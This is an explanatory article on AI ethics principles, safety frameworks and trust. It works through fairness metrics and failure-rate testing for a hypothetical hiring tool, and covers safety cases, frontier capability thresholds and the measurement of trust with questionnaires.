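# Whether AI ethics principles and safety frameworks produce measurable trust in deployed systems

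## Principles, safety frameworks and trust: what the terms mean

AI ethics principles are published statements of the values that an AI system should respect, such as fairness, transparency, privacy and human oversight. A safety framework is a procedure for identifying how a system could cause harm, setting a limit on the risk, and requiring evidence that the system stays within it. Governments, international bodies and companies have issued many documents of both kinds, often arguing that people will trust and use AI systems once developers follow these documents.

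Official texts make this claim with little qualification. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote in its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (December 2018) that an ethical approach "will generate user trust and facilitate broader uptake of AI". On the day the group presented its final guidelines in April 2019, the Commission issued a policy paper titled *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (examined in Gasparotti and Hoffmann's *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, 2019). The stated aim of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is to foster "innovation and trust in AI". In its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) predicts that managing the risks of AI will help to "enhance trustworthiness, and in turn, cultivate public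 trust".

The NIST sentence contains two predictions, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that organisations that manage risk will build systems that deserve more trust. The second is that the public will somehow learn of the improvement and trust the systems more.

### Ethics principles

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and it publishes the principle that the software will treat applicants fairly. The principle names a value but doesn't specify which groups of applicants the company should compare, on what measure, or how large a difference would count as unfair.

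The best-known European list has the same character. Under the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a trustworthy system is lawful, ethical and robust, and it meets seven requirements:

- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and a human can supervise the system.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, and there is a fallback plan in case something goes wrong.
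- Privacy and data governance: the developer protects personal data, looks after its quality and controls access to it.
- Transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system, what its limits are, and how it reached a decision, in terms suited to them.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people with disabilities.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits everyone, including future generations, and does not damage the environment.
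- Accountability: someone answers for the outcomes, auditors can examine the algorithms and data, and people who suffer harm can obtain redress.

The OECD's five principles cover many of the same topics: inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The OECD revised the principles in 2024 and counts 47 adherents.

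### Safety frameworks

*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", where risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, and one of Habli's examples is a driving system that misclassifies a "slow down" sign in fog. Safety engineers estimate how often the error would occur and how serious the resulting crashes would be. Someone then has to decide how much of that risk is acceptable, and the developer has to show that the car stays within that limit. Developers usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

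The word "unacceptable" makes the definition less technical than it looks. Habli treats acceptability as a social judgement and argues that the people who would bear the risk, or representatives they trust, should take part in making it. A regulator could calculate how many crashes to expect from the misread sign but would still have to judge how many are acceptable.

Three types of document go by the name of safety framework, and they differ in what they govern and in who sets the limit.

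Engineering safety standards govern a product. ISO 26262, for example, is the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. Aviation has gone further than most industries. *The terminology of AI regulation* (Coleman, Baldridge and Demanuele) describes rules that cover the design, manufacture and maintenance of the aircraft, the competence of the crew, and the conduct of the flight. These limits come largely from regulators and technical committees outside the company.

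Organisation-wide risk management governs how a company or agency runs its AI work. The NIST framework has four functions, which are Govern (policies and responsibilities), Map (a system's context and risks), Measure, and Manage. Adoption is voluntary. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so each organisation decides how much risk it will bear, subject to applicable laws and industry rules. Two organisations could both follow it and reach opposite decisions about releasing the same system. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the agency is revising version 1.0, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for a version aimed at critical infrastructure. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, and outside auditors can certify an organisation against it. The certificate covers the organisation's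 processes and does not guarantee that a particular product is safe.

A frontier safety framework is a set of rules that a developer writes for its own most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published one. The developer commits that if tests show a model has reached a certain level of dangerous capability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, it will have certain safeguards in place before going further. The frameworks are based on capabilities partly because ordinary hazard analysis needs a defined use, and a general-purpose model has none. This difficulty is central to Habli's argument. A developer can list the hazards of a system that reads signs, but a language model might be used in a clinic, a law office or a school, and the companies that deploy it there often cannot inspect the model or its training data well enough to estimate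 the risk.

### Where the two families overlap

Safety is itself an ethics principle. It is the second of the EU's seven requirements and the fourth of the OECD's five principles. NIST's list of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI also combines safety and ethics. Only three would be familiar to a safety engineer: the system works reliably for its intended purpose, it does not endanger people, property or the environment, and it withstands attacks and unexpected events. The other four could come from a list of ethics principles. They are accountability (which NIST pairs with transparency), outputs that people can explain and interpret, privacy protection, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias.

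A recent example comes from American banking. In the United States the OCC (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, has given bank examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI. It places testing, cybersecurity and operational resilience alongside human oversight, privacy and transparency. (The framework's term for the technology is "Super Intelligence", the wording that a September 2026 executive order imposed on federal agencies, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.)

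Habli goes further and makes safety part of an ethical argument. The developer has to argue, as the top claim, that the system's benefits, the risk that remains after safeguards, and the limits the system places on people's autonomy are distributed equitably among everyone it affects. A system that is safe on average could still fail this test if, for instance, one group carries most of the remaining risk while another gets the benefits.

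Principles and safety frameworks differ mostly in form. A list of principles names values, while a safety framework sets out a procedure that includes a limit, though the organisation must set that limit itself under NIST's framework. The EU group saw this gap in its own guidelines and in July 2020 published a checklist that developers can use to assess themselves. Such attempts do not show that a value such as fairness can be turned into a pass-or-fail test without losing its meaning.

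### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system and its maker that would justify trusting it, whether or not anyone does. Trust is an attitude. Coleman and colleagues take their definition from John Lee and Katrina See, who in 2004 described trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. Researchers mostly learn about this attitude by asking people, and stated trust is what people report. Reliance is the behaviour of following a system's advice or delegating a decision to it.

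Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, argue that writing on AI ethics regularly confuses trust with trustworthiness. They point out that a trustworthy system may not be trusted, and that people can trust a system that does not deserve it. Patients who dislike computers in medicine may distrust a sound diagnostic program, while a chatbot that invents facts may win users' trust by writing well. People who trust a system too much use it where it is unsafe, and people who trust it too little miss out on a useful tool. The better aim is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how well the system performs. By that measure, an ethics label that raised trust in good and bad systems alike would confirm the prediction in the EU draft but leave users worse off.

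Trust also differs from reliance. Duenser and Douglas point out that people may have to use a technology at work even though they distrust the company behind it. Conversely, someone can report high trust in a navigation app on a questionnaire and still ignore its directions on a familiar road. Researchers can therefore infer little about attitudes from usage figures, and cannot reliably predict use from attitudes.

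Trust matters where a person cannot check. Duenser and Douglas discuss an argument that transparency, one of the principles, gives people more control and less uncertainty, and so reduces their need for trust. If that is right, a company could fully meet the transparency requirement and see no rise in trust because its customers had begun to check for themselves, and it would be odd to count that as a failure.

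### Whom people trust

Some philosophers hold that people can depend on a machine but cannot trust it, since a machine has no intentions and cannot betray anyone. This matters in practice because much of what looks like trust in AI may be trust in people. In *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework*, its response to the EU text, the campaigning organisation AlgorithmWatch complained that the text was vague about who was to trust whom, and about whether the trust was meant to be in the AI or the people behind it. AlgorithmWatch also asked what an untrustworthy AI would look like, and what legal consequences would follow from deploying one.

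Trust in AI can have at least three objects. People may trust the system itself, because of its record or because they understand how it works. Duenser and Douglas call this rational trust, and it requires information that most AI users lack. People may instead trust the maker. Someone who has had years of good service from a company's phones may extend that goodwill to the company's chatbot, which is known as trust transfer. Distrust can transfer in the same way. Finally, people may trust a regulator, auditor or certifier, or the rules that the maker claims to follow. Duenser and Douglas call trust that rests on rules and formal controls procedural trust.

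Principles and safety frameworks depend heavily on procedural trust, since few users will inspect a hazard analysis. Duenser and Douglas see two weaknesses in this kind of trust. It may develop when both the maker and the public accept the procedure as legitimate, but AI developers face few legal or professional penalties for breaking ethics principles. Controls can also lower the maker's standing, because people may attribute its good conduct to the rules. An airline that maintains its aircraft well only to keep its licence gets less credit for character than one that would do so anyway, even if both are equally safe.

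It also matters whose trust a study measures. A doctor may consider a diagnostic tool trustworthy while the patient does not. The patient never uses the tool but has to depend on it, its supplier and the doctor. Most studies question the direct users of a system, who in this case would be doctors.

### The chain from document to behaviour

For the claim in the official texts to be true, several things have to happen, and no single type of study covers them all. After the company with the hiring software publishes its fairness principle, its engineers have to change how they work, perhaps by comparing the rankings of equally qualified men and women before each release. That change has to make the rankings fairer. Employers and applicants then have to see some sign of the improvement, such as a certificate or a published audit, believe it, and trust the software more as a result. Finally, the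 added trust has to lead employers to use the rankings and applicants to apply through the system.

| Link | What has to happen | Evidence that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Document to practice | Developers change how they design, test or release systems | Studies of developers' decisions; company records |
| Practice to system | The new practice makes the system safer, fairer or more reliable | Tests of the system; error and accident rates in use |
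| System to visible sign | Outsiders can see a sign of quality that poor systems do not also carry | Comparison of labels, certificates and disclosures with measured performance |
| Sign to belief | People who see the sign trust the system more | Experiments that vary the sign and then ask about trust |
| Belief to behaviour | People who trust the system more also rely on it more | Experiments that record choices; data on actual use |

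The organizations that publish these documents have generally announced the chain's result without first testing the chain. In its 2023 framework, NIST left for future work the evaluation of the framework's effectiveness, including ways to measure whether AI systems become more trustworthy. That evaluation concerns the second link in the chain, and public trust comes two links later.

Duenser and Douglas searched a collection of papers on responsible AI for discussions of trust and read 172 in depth, sorting them by Australia's eight official AI ethics principles. Of these, 108 covered transparency and explainability, 23 accountability, 23 reliability and safety, 20 fairness, and 8 contestability, the ability to challenge a decision. Many of the papers on transparency assumed that it would build trust. In the experiments that existed, explanations sometimes made people more willing to trust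 a system, and transparency sometimes made them less willing. Duenser and Douglas found little evidence in either direction for the other principles. Their colleagues had assembled the collection for a review of design patterns, so it may have missed experiments in psychology journals, but it still gives a fair picture of what people who write about responsible AI took for granted.

A good system can also lose the public's trust at the third or fourth link. Coleman and colleagues give the example of the full-body scanners that airports introduced in the 2000s. The scanners added security, but many passengers saw them as an intrusion on their privacy. Coleman and colleagues conclude that safety alone will not be enough to build trust in AI.

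Trust and use can also grow without the earlier links. A company can put a label on software that it has not changed, people may trust a new product because they know the brand, and an employer can make the product compulsory. Any of these could explain a survey that finds high trust in AI in a country with many published principles. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to vary either the system or the sign, such as a label, while holding the other constant, and measure what people do as well as what they say.

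## How principles and safety frameworks become checkable requirements

Operationalisation means turning a general requirement into a procedure or measurement that a system can pass or fail. To apply an ethics principle, the developer has to find a way to measure a value, whereas a safety framework starts with a particular harm and requires the developer to decide how much risk of it to accept. The hiring software from the previous section can go through both processes. Suppose it reads applications, selects some people for interview, and rejects the others before any recruiter sees them.

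### From a fairness principle to a pass mark

The company has published the principle that the tool will treat applicants fairly. Its staff now need questions they can answer about the tool, and many would turn to the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), the checklist that followed the EU guidelines. The group drew on feedback from the European Commission's pilot of an earlier version in the second half of 2019, including fifty in-depth interviews with companies. It recommends that developers, lawyers, managers and front-line staff fill in the list together. On fairness, they record whether their definition is commonly used, whether they considered others, whether they consulted the communities affected, and whether they have a metric for testing the definition they chose. The list's glossary defines fairness in general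 terms, but the list prescribes no metric or threshold. Organisations may skip questions, and the group does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements.

The company therefore has to choose a metric. Suppose 100 people apply from group A, 60 of them qualified, and the tool selects 30. Another 100 apply from group B, 40 of them qualified, and the tool selects 20. Everyone it selects is qualified.

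One common metric compares selection rates. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a group's selection rate suggests adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest rate for any group. Group B's rate is 0.20 and group A's is 0.30, so the ratio is 0.67 and the tool fails. Another metric, which computer scientists call equal opportunity, compares selection rates among qualified applicants only. The tool selects half of them in each group, so it passes. A third metric covers only rejected applicants, and group A does worse on it.

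| Metric | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants selected | 30 of 100 (0.30) | 20 of 100 (0.20) | Group B does worse |
| Share of qualified applicants selected | 30 of 60 (0.50) | 20 of 40 (0.50) | Equal |
| Share of rejected applicants who were qualified | 30 of 70 (0.43) | 20 of 80 (0.25) | Group A does worse |

The verdicts differ because the groups contain different shares of qualified people. When everyone selected is qualified, a group's selection rate is the share who are qualified multiplied by the share of those people the tool selects. The rate is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for group A and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for group B, a ratio of 0.67. A perfect tool would select all 60 qualified people in group A and all 40 in group B, so it would have the same ratio and fail the same rule.

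The company could pass the four-fifths rule by selecting 24 people from group B. If all 24 were qualified, the tool would then select 60% of group B's qualified applicants and 50% of group A's. The company could also pass by cutting group A's selections from 30 to 25, without selecting any more people from group B.

The right metric depends partly on how the company decided who was qualified. If "qualified" means holding a licence that the job legally requires, there is a good argument for comparing only licence holders. If it means resembling the staff whom managers promoted in the past, and those managers favoured group A, then treating "qualified" people equally would preserve the old bias, and the gap in selection rates would be the better metric.

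The samples are also small. Even if the tool had the same underlying selection rate for both groups, a gap of 10 points or more would appear by chance about one time in ten. The apparent equality is also uncertain, because with 60 and 40 qualified applicants, the margin of error on the difference between the two rates is about 20 percentage points either way. Reducing that margin to 5 points would require about 770 qualified applicants from each group.

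The company could use any of these metrics and truthfully answer yes to ALTAI's fairness questions. *All that glitters is not gold* (Rees and Müller, 2022) compares the ethics documents of Google, the UK government, the EU and the engineering association IEEE, and concludes that such documents need a measurable component. It likens requiring AI to be robust to telling a person to be good. But the three metrics in the table are all measurable and still give conflicting results, so the company also needs a reason for choosing one and a pass mark.

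### Other principles

More technical principles raise similar problems. *From AI Principles to AI Assurance* (Cross, Gutmann and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by staff at Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, tried to turn the principle of accuracy into criteria for outside auditors. It covers systems that detect terrorist content and child sexual abuse online, for which the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires an accreditation scheme. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such systems when illegal material is rare. If one image in 10,000 is illegal, a detector that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time. Auditors therefore have to check separately how much illegal material a detector misses and how much lawful material it flags, and someone has to decide how many errors of each kind to allow.

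Cross and colleagues argue that principles are hard to audit because they are subjective, each application needs its own criteria, and the information auditors gather may be unreliable. A better metric does not make that information more reliable. If the company behind the hiring tool chose which past applications an auditor could see, the auditor could calculate every ratio correctly and still reach the wrong answer.

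Some principles can hardly be measured. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Ethics*, sorted Australia's eight principles into two groups. Engineers can treat five of them (well-being, human-centred values, fairness, privacy and security, and reliability and safety) much like other software qualities. Only some of these, such as reliability, can be expressed as a number. For others, a reviewer has to check whether the developers followed good practice. Zhu and colleagues class the other three, transparency, contestability and accountability, as matters of governance. For contestability, the company could promise every rejected applicant an appeal within 14 days. An auditor could easily confirm that the appeals process exists, even if it never overturned a decision.

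The most detailed recent attempt to get from principles to practice comes from AIOLIA, an EU-funded project. Bayerl, Lawlor and colleagues (2026), in *Operational ethics guidelines on use cases related to human behaviour and cognition*, point out that ALTAI leaves practitioners to work out which measures are sufficient and how to tell whether they have succeeded. They propose four steps:

1. Choose the principles that matter for the system, such as transparency.
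2. Break each principle into components. Transparency might consist of traceability, explainability and communication.
3. Choose practical measures for each component. For traceability, these could include logging the system's decisions and documenting its data.
4. Check with the people involved that the principles, components and measures are complete and correctly described.

Researchers and industry partners worked through six cases, including medical imaging, safety analysis for cars, and the use of deepfakes in grief therapy. They arrived at 12 principles, 37 components and 175 measures, 101 technical and 74 organisational. The categories varied between cases. Privacy was a separate principle for virtual assistants, part of avoiding harm in medical imaging, and part of autonomy in grief therapy. Bayerl and colleagues conclude that a tidy framework based on principles "is an illusion".

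The partners also described how to verify each measure. This is more than ALTAI provides, but it mostly helps a reviewer confirm that a measure is in place. For example, a company can prove that its hiring tool logs every decision without settling how much logging makes the tool transparent enough.

### From a hazard to a tested limit

A safety engineer would start with the ways the tool could cause harm. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), an established method, a team applies prompts such as "none", "late" or "other than" to each step of a process. For the hiring tool, "none" might suggest an application that never receives a score, and "other than" might suggest an applicant who receives someone else's score. In another method, System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), engineers list the actions by which one part of a system controls another and ask when each action would be unsafe.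 Rejecting an applicant is one such action, and it is unsafe when the tool has misread the application.

Suppose the hazard is that the hiring tool misreads an application and rejects the applicant because of it. The team next judges the severity. A lost interview is a small harm compared with a car crash, but the applicant may never learn of the mistake, and if many employers use the same tool, it could happen to the same person repeatedly. The team then sets a limit, say one wrongful rejection of this kind per 1,000 applications. An employer with 200,000 applicants a year could still wrongly reject up to 200 of them within that limit. The company has decided for itself that this is acceptable, whereas in aviation a regulator would probably make that decision.

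The team now has to test whether the tool is within the limit. The simplest plan is to run it on applications whose contents the team already knows and to require that no failure occurs. Let p be the failure rate that the team wants to rule out, and n the number of test applications. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance that all n succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The team wants this chance to be small, so that a bad tool would rarely get through by luck. If C is the confidence it wants, the chance should be no more than 1 − C:

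(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides, and using the fact that ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, gives

n ≈ −ln(1 − C) / p

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is 3.0, so with p at 1 in 1,000 the team needs about 3,000 applications without a failure. At 99% confidence it needs about 4,600. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million at 95% confidence, it would need about 3 million, which is one reason engineers cannot establish very low failure rates by testing alone.

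The 95% describes the test. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, the tool would get through 3,000 applications without a failure at most 5% of the time. The plan is also likely to reject some good tools. A tool that fails on average once in 3,000 applications is well within the limit but has a 63% chance of failing at least once during the test. Allowing one failure gives such a tool a better chance of passing but requires about 4,700 applications.

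### Why a result expires

The formula assumes that the test applications resemble those the tool will process in use. Suppose the tool misreads only scanned applications, and wrongly rejects 1 in 100 of them. If 1% of applications are scans, the overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and the tool will probably pass. The employer then starts recruiting through job centres that scan paper forms, and the share of scans rises to 30%. The software hasn't changed, but the failure rate is now 3 in 1,000, three times the limit.

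A change to the model has a similar effect. The 3,000 results apply only to the version that produced them, because retraining can alter a system's answers to inputs it used to handle well. Levene, Adel and colleagues (2024), in *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems*, contrast machine learning with conventional software. A sorting program has one correct output, and any error points to a bug that a programmer can find. Engineers judge a machine-learning system by the proportion of its decisions that are correct, and new data can change that proportion. Levene and colleagues, who work at the UK's National Physical Laboratory, therefore treat risk analysis, testing and measurement as a cycle that continues while the system is in use. ALTAI includes a question about whether the organisation can tell when a changed system needs a new review.

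Fairness ratios go out of date for the same reasons. For example, a new job advertisement that attracts different applicants can quickly change the ratio of selection rates.

### The safety case

The test result covers one hazard. To show that the tool as a whole is acceptably safe, the company would write a safety case. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) explains how such cases work. A safety case starts with a main claim and the use and setting to which it applies. The engineers break this claim into smaller ones, explain why these would together support it, and continue until each claim is supported by evidence, writing down their assumptions as well. Many use a standard diagram format, the Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s.

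For the hiring tool, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe for screening applications to office jobs at one employer. Four smaller claims could support it:

- The team has found the important hazards. The evidence is the record of the HAZOP study.
- Misreading causes fewer than 1 wrongful rejection in 1,000 applications. The evidence is the 3,000 clean tests, on the assumption that incoming applications look like the test set.
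- Recruiters catch failures that the tests missed. The evidence is a weekly check of a random sample of rejections.
- A new version, or a new source of applicants, leads to a new test. The evidence is the company's procedure for approving changes.

This structure lets a critic challenge specific parts of the case. An assessor who learns about the job centres can dispute the assumption in the second claim, which leaves the main claim unsupported until the team has tested on scans.

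Safety cases spread in response to accidents and growing complexity. After the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, a public inquiry under Lord Cullen led the UK to adopt them for its offshore industry. The car standard ISO 26262 requires them because vehicle electronics and supply chains have become complicated. In defence, aviation and healthcare, regulators often use them when deciding whether to approve a system before anyone uses it. A hiring tool usually has no such regulator, so the company might be the only one to read its own safety case.

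### How a frontier safety framework runs

The hiring tool may run on a general-purpose model from another company, and that model's developer may have a frontier safety framework. Such a framework governs the release of the model and has little to do with job applicants. It typically works in four steps:

1. The developer defines a capability threshold, for example that the model could substantially help someone with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon.
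2. It evaluates the model. Specialists may set it technical questions and laboratory planning tasks, or compare how well novices do with and without its help.
3. If the model has reached the threshold, or if the developer cannot rule this out, the framework requires certain safeguards. These may include filters that block dangerous answers and stronger security against theft of the model.
4. Senior staff decide whether the safeguards are adequate and whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back.

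A developer can apply stricter safeguards because it is uncertain whether a model has crossed a threshold, as well as because tests show that it has. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not confirmed this.

These limits are much harder to express as a number than the failure rate of a component. Engineers can run thousands of identical valves under realistic conditions and count the failures. There is no comparable record of people using AI to make biological weapons, so the developer has to measure something else, such as scores on virology questions, and then estimate how much a model with a high score would help a real attacker. A low score is also weak evidence, because better prompts or additional tools may later reveal an ability that the evaluators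 missed.

The zero-failure formula is also unreliable when someone is trying to cause the failure. Suppose one in 10,000 phrasings of a dangerous request gets past a model's filters. A test of 3,000 random phrasings would probably find none. But an attacker does not choose at random, and can search for a phrasing that works, use it repeatedly and share it. Developers therefore pay specialists to attack the safeguards. A failed attack shows that those specialists did not succeed in the time they had, which is difficult to turn into a probability.

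### Comparing the routes

| | Ethics principle | Product safety framework | Frontier safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Usually the company, which picks the metric and the threshold | Regulators and technical committees in established industries; elsewhere the company | The model's developer |
| What counts as failure | A result outside the chosen threshold, or a missing measure | A hazard that occurs more often than the limit allows | A model at the threshold without adequate safeguards |
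| Evidence needed | Answers to a checklist; results broken down by group | Hazard analysis, tests and records from use, joined in a safety case | Capability evaluations and attempts to defeat the safeguards |
| What it tends to leave out | How certain the result is, and how severe each failure would be | Who bears the remaining risk, and harms that nobody listed | Ordinary harms, such as an unfair ranking |

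A fairness metric can reveal failures concentrated in one group, which an average failure rate hides. Suppose an employer's tool misreads 1 in 1,000 applications overall, which meets its limit. If group B makes up 10% of applicants and all the misread applications are theirs, the tool misreads 1 in 100 of group B's applications. The team could require the limit to hold for each group separately, but it would first have to identify the groups and would then need about 3,000 tests without a failure for each one.

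The safety route requires the team to state how often a failure may happen and how sure it wants to be that the system stays within that limit. The company's equal selection rates had a margin of error of 20 percentage points, and neither the four-fifths rule nor ALTAI's fairness questions led it to notice.

In the AIOLIA project, industry partners found it easier to talk about risk than about ethics, and Bayerl and colleagues advise using the language of risk to find common ground. This advice is sensible, but the risks that motivated these partners included inefficiency and legal trouble, which are risks to the organisation. Harm to other people may pose no risk to the company, for example when an applicant is denied an interview and never finds out why.

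### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Medicine suggests that ethics principles can guide practice. Four principles have shaped its training and policy for decades: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) counts at least 84 public and private initiatives that had issued AI principles, and notes that the AI principles closely resemble the medical ones. He argues that the medical principles work because of the institutions around them, which AI development lacks.

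Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a legal duty to act in the patient's interest. The company behind the hiring tool has duties to its shareholders and sells to employers, and the applicant is neither a shareholder nor a customer. Medicine also has a long record of failures and corrections. The American Medical Association has been revising its code since 1847, and the Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on human beings. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable shared idea of what a good developer does.

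Medicine also has ways of turning principles into decisions. When treating patients, doctors usually rely on hospital policy, ethics committee rulings and earlier cases rather than reasoning directly from a principle such as justice. A negligent doctor can be sued or lose their licence to practise, whereas a software engineer who breaks a professional association's code of conduct can be expelled from the association but keep working.

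Mittelstadt notes that "fairness" and "dignity" are what philosophers call essentially contested concepts, meaning that reasonable people hold conflicting views of what they require. Organisations can all sign a principle without settling those conflicts, but whoever writes the requirement has to choose between the views. In the hiring example, everyone at the company could support fairness and still disagree about which row of the table to choose. Mittelstadt's proposals include licensing the developers of high-risk systems, publishing case studies of commercial systems, and holding organisations responsible as well as individuals.

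Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, is harsher, calling the principles "meaningless", "isolated" and "toothless". Others accept much of Mittelstadt's diagnosis but see more use in principles. According to *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024), principles give developers a common vocabulary and a starting point for working out how each value applies to a particular system. This modest defence is fair, since without the word "fairness" the company might never have compared the two groups. Porter and colleagues also defend principles, arguing that companies will find them harder to ignore as regulators build them into guidance and approval.

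That has begun to happen. The UK accreditation scheme makes an accuracy requirement legally binding for one kind of system. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes recruitment software as high-risk and requires its providers to manage risks. Neither makes AI development a profession like medicine, but that may not be necessary. After the Piper Alpha disaster, Britain improved accountability offshore by requiring safety cases for installations, without first giving everyone who worked on them a common professional code.

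Professional norms could also come from the field in which a system is used. Hospitals that use diagnostic tools already have ethics committees, and the standards that occupational psychologists apply to selection tests could also apply to hiring tools. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) reports that most academic work on the moral alignment of AI overlooks the ethics of particular professions, and that general principles seem too general from within a profession.

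These replies weaken Mittelstadt's point about accountability more than his point about contested concepts. The offshore safety regime could work in part because everyone agreed that an explosion was a failure, but not everyone agrees that a selection ratio of 0.67 is one. A law can settle the question in practice by naming a metric, but people who prefer another metric would still have grounds to call the result unfair.

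### An ethical safety case

If safety engineering has the better procedure and ethics covers more concerns, it makes sense to combine them. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) suggested that a company's internal auditors treat failure to meet one of the company's declared principles as the risk to analyse. A hiring company would then list "unfair rejection" as a hazard alongside "misread application".

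Porter and colleagues go further and build a template for a whole ethical argument, structured as a safety case. Its main claim is that using a system for a stated purpose in a stated setting will be ethically acceptable. They define a use as acceptable if the people affected "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it". A justice argument supports this claim by applying the test of equitable distribution that Habli also uses. It draws on three further arguments, about benefits, harms and autonomy, each of which produces a table showing what each group receives or bears. A transparency argument provides the information needed for all the others.

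For the hiring tool, the tables might show that the employer saves several hundred hours of reading, that 50 qualified people get interviews, and that 50 other qualified people (30 from group A and 20 from group B) do not. Applicants from both groups lose some control because they cannot speak to whoever is deciding. The tables give more information than the four-fifths rule or the 3,000 tests could, and they list the employer's gains alongside the applicants' losses.

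Someone still has to decide what goes into the tables. The company might leave out people who never applied because they had heard that a machine would read their application. It also has to judge whether the hours saved benefit future applicants, who may get quicker answers, or only the employer. Porter and colleagues want the people affected to help build and check each case. That should reveal omissions, but somebody has to choose the participants and decide what to do when they disagree.

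The hardest judgement is whether the distribution is equitable. A representative of group B could object that its members get two interviews for every three that go to group A, and the employer could reply that the tool treats qualified people alike. The template contains no rule for choosing between these arguments. Porter and colleagues explain that "reasonably reject" is a normative test, since somebody will object to almost any decision. The company therefore could not settle the question by surveying applicants. It has to judge whose objection is reasonable, which reopens the dispute over what fairness requires.

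Porter and colleagues accept this. They describe the template as a support for human deliberation, warn against working through it mechanically, and say that principles alone will not guarantee ethical AI. The template's practical advantage is that it locates the disagreement in a written argument. A regulator or an applicants' group could find the claim that the distribution is equitable, read the reasons for it and contest them, which they could not do with the principle of fairness alone. Porter and colleagues illustrated the template with an imaginary robo-taxi service and left evaluating it on real systems to later work.

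## How trust in an AI system is measured

Researchers measure trust in an AI system either by asking people about their trust or by recording what they do with the system's output. A company that has tested its hiring tool and written a safety case still needs such measurements to know whether recruiters and applicants trust the tool. The two methods can give different results for the same people. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people with higher questionnaire scores followed an AI system's advice more often, but the scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

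### Questionnaires

Most researchers measure trust in AI with questionnaires. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measure it this way. The most common questionnaire is the Trust between People and Automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive".

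Jian and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.95 between trust and distrust and concluded that the two were opposite ends of a single dimension. Researchers who accept this conclusion reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 1 becomes a 7, and average all 12 ratings into one trust score.

Scharowski and colleagues tested whether this works for AI. They showed 1,485 people in the United States two short videos each, one of a chatbot and one of an automated car. One system behaved well and the other badly. In the bad versions, the chatbot stated that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown, and the car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. Participants filled in the scale after each video. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method, to test whether a single attitude could explain the pattern of answers. That model fitted poorly. A model with separate factors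 for trust and distrust fitted much better, although one of the three measures of fit was still outside the recommended range. According to *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), Spain and colleagues had found the same two factors for conventional automation in 2008.

The correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70, so each accounted for about half of the variation in the other. Even this figure may overstate how closely they are linked for any one system, because it combines answers about good and bad systems.

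Combining trust and distrust into one score can make very different people look alike. Someone who has never used a chatbot might answer "not at all" to all 12 statements, having no reason for either trust or distrust, and would score 3.5. Someone who answered "extremely" to everything would score 4.5. Both scores are close to the midpoint of 4, but the second person reports both strong trust and strong distrust. It is reasonable to feel both about a chatbot that writes good poems and invents scientific references, an example from Scharowski and colleagues. They recommend reporting trust and distrust separately.

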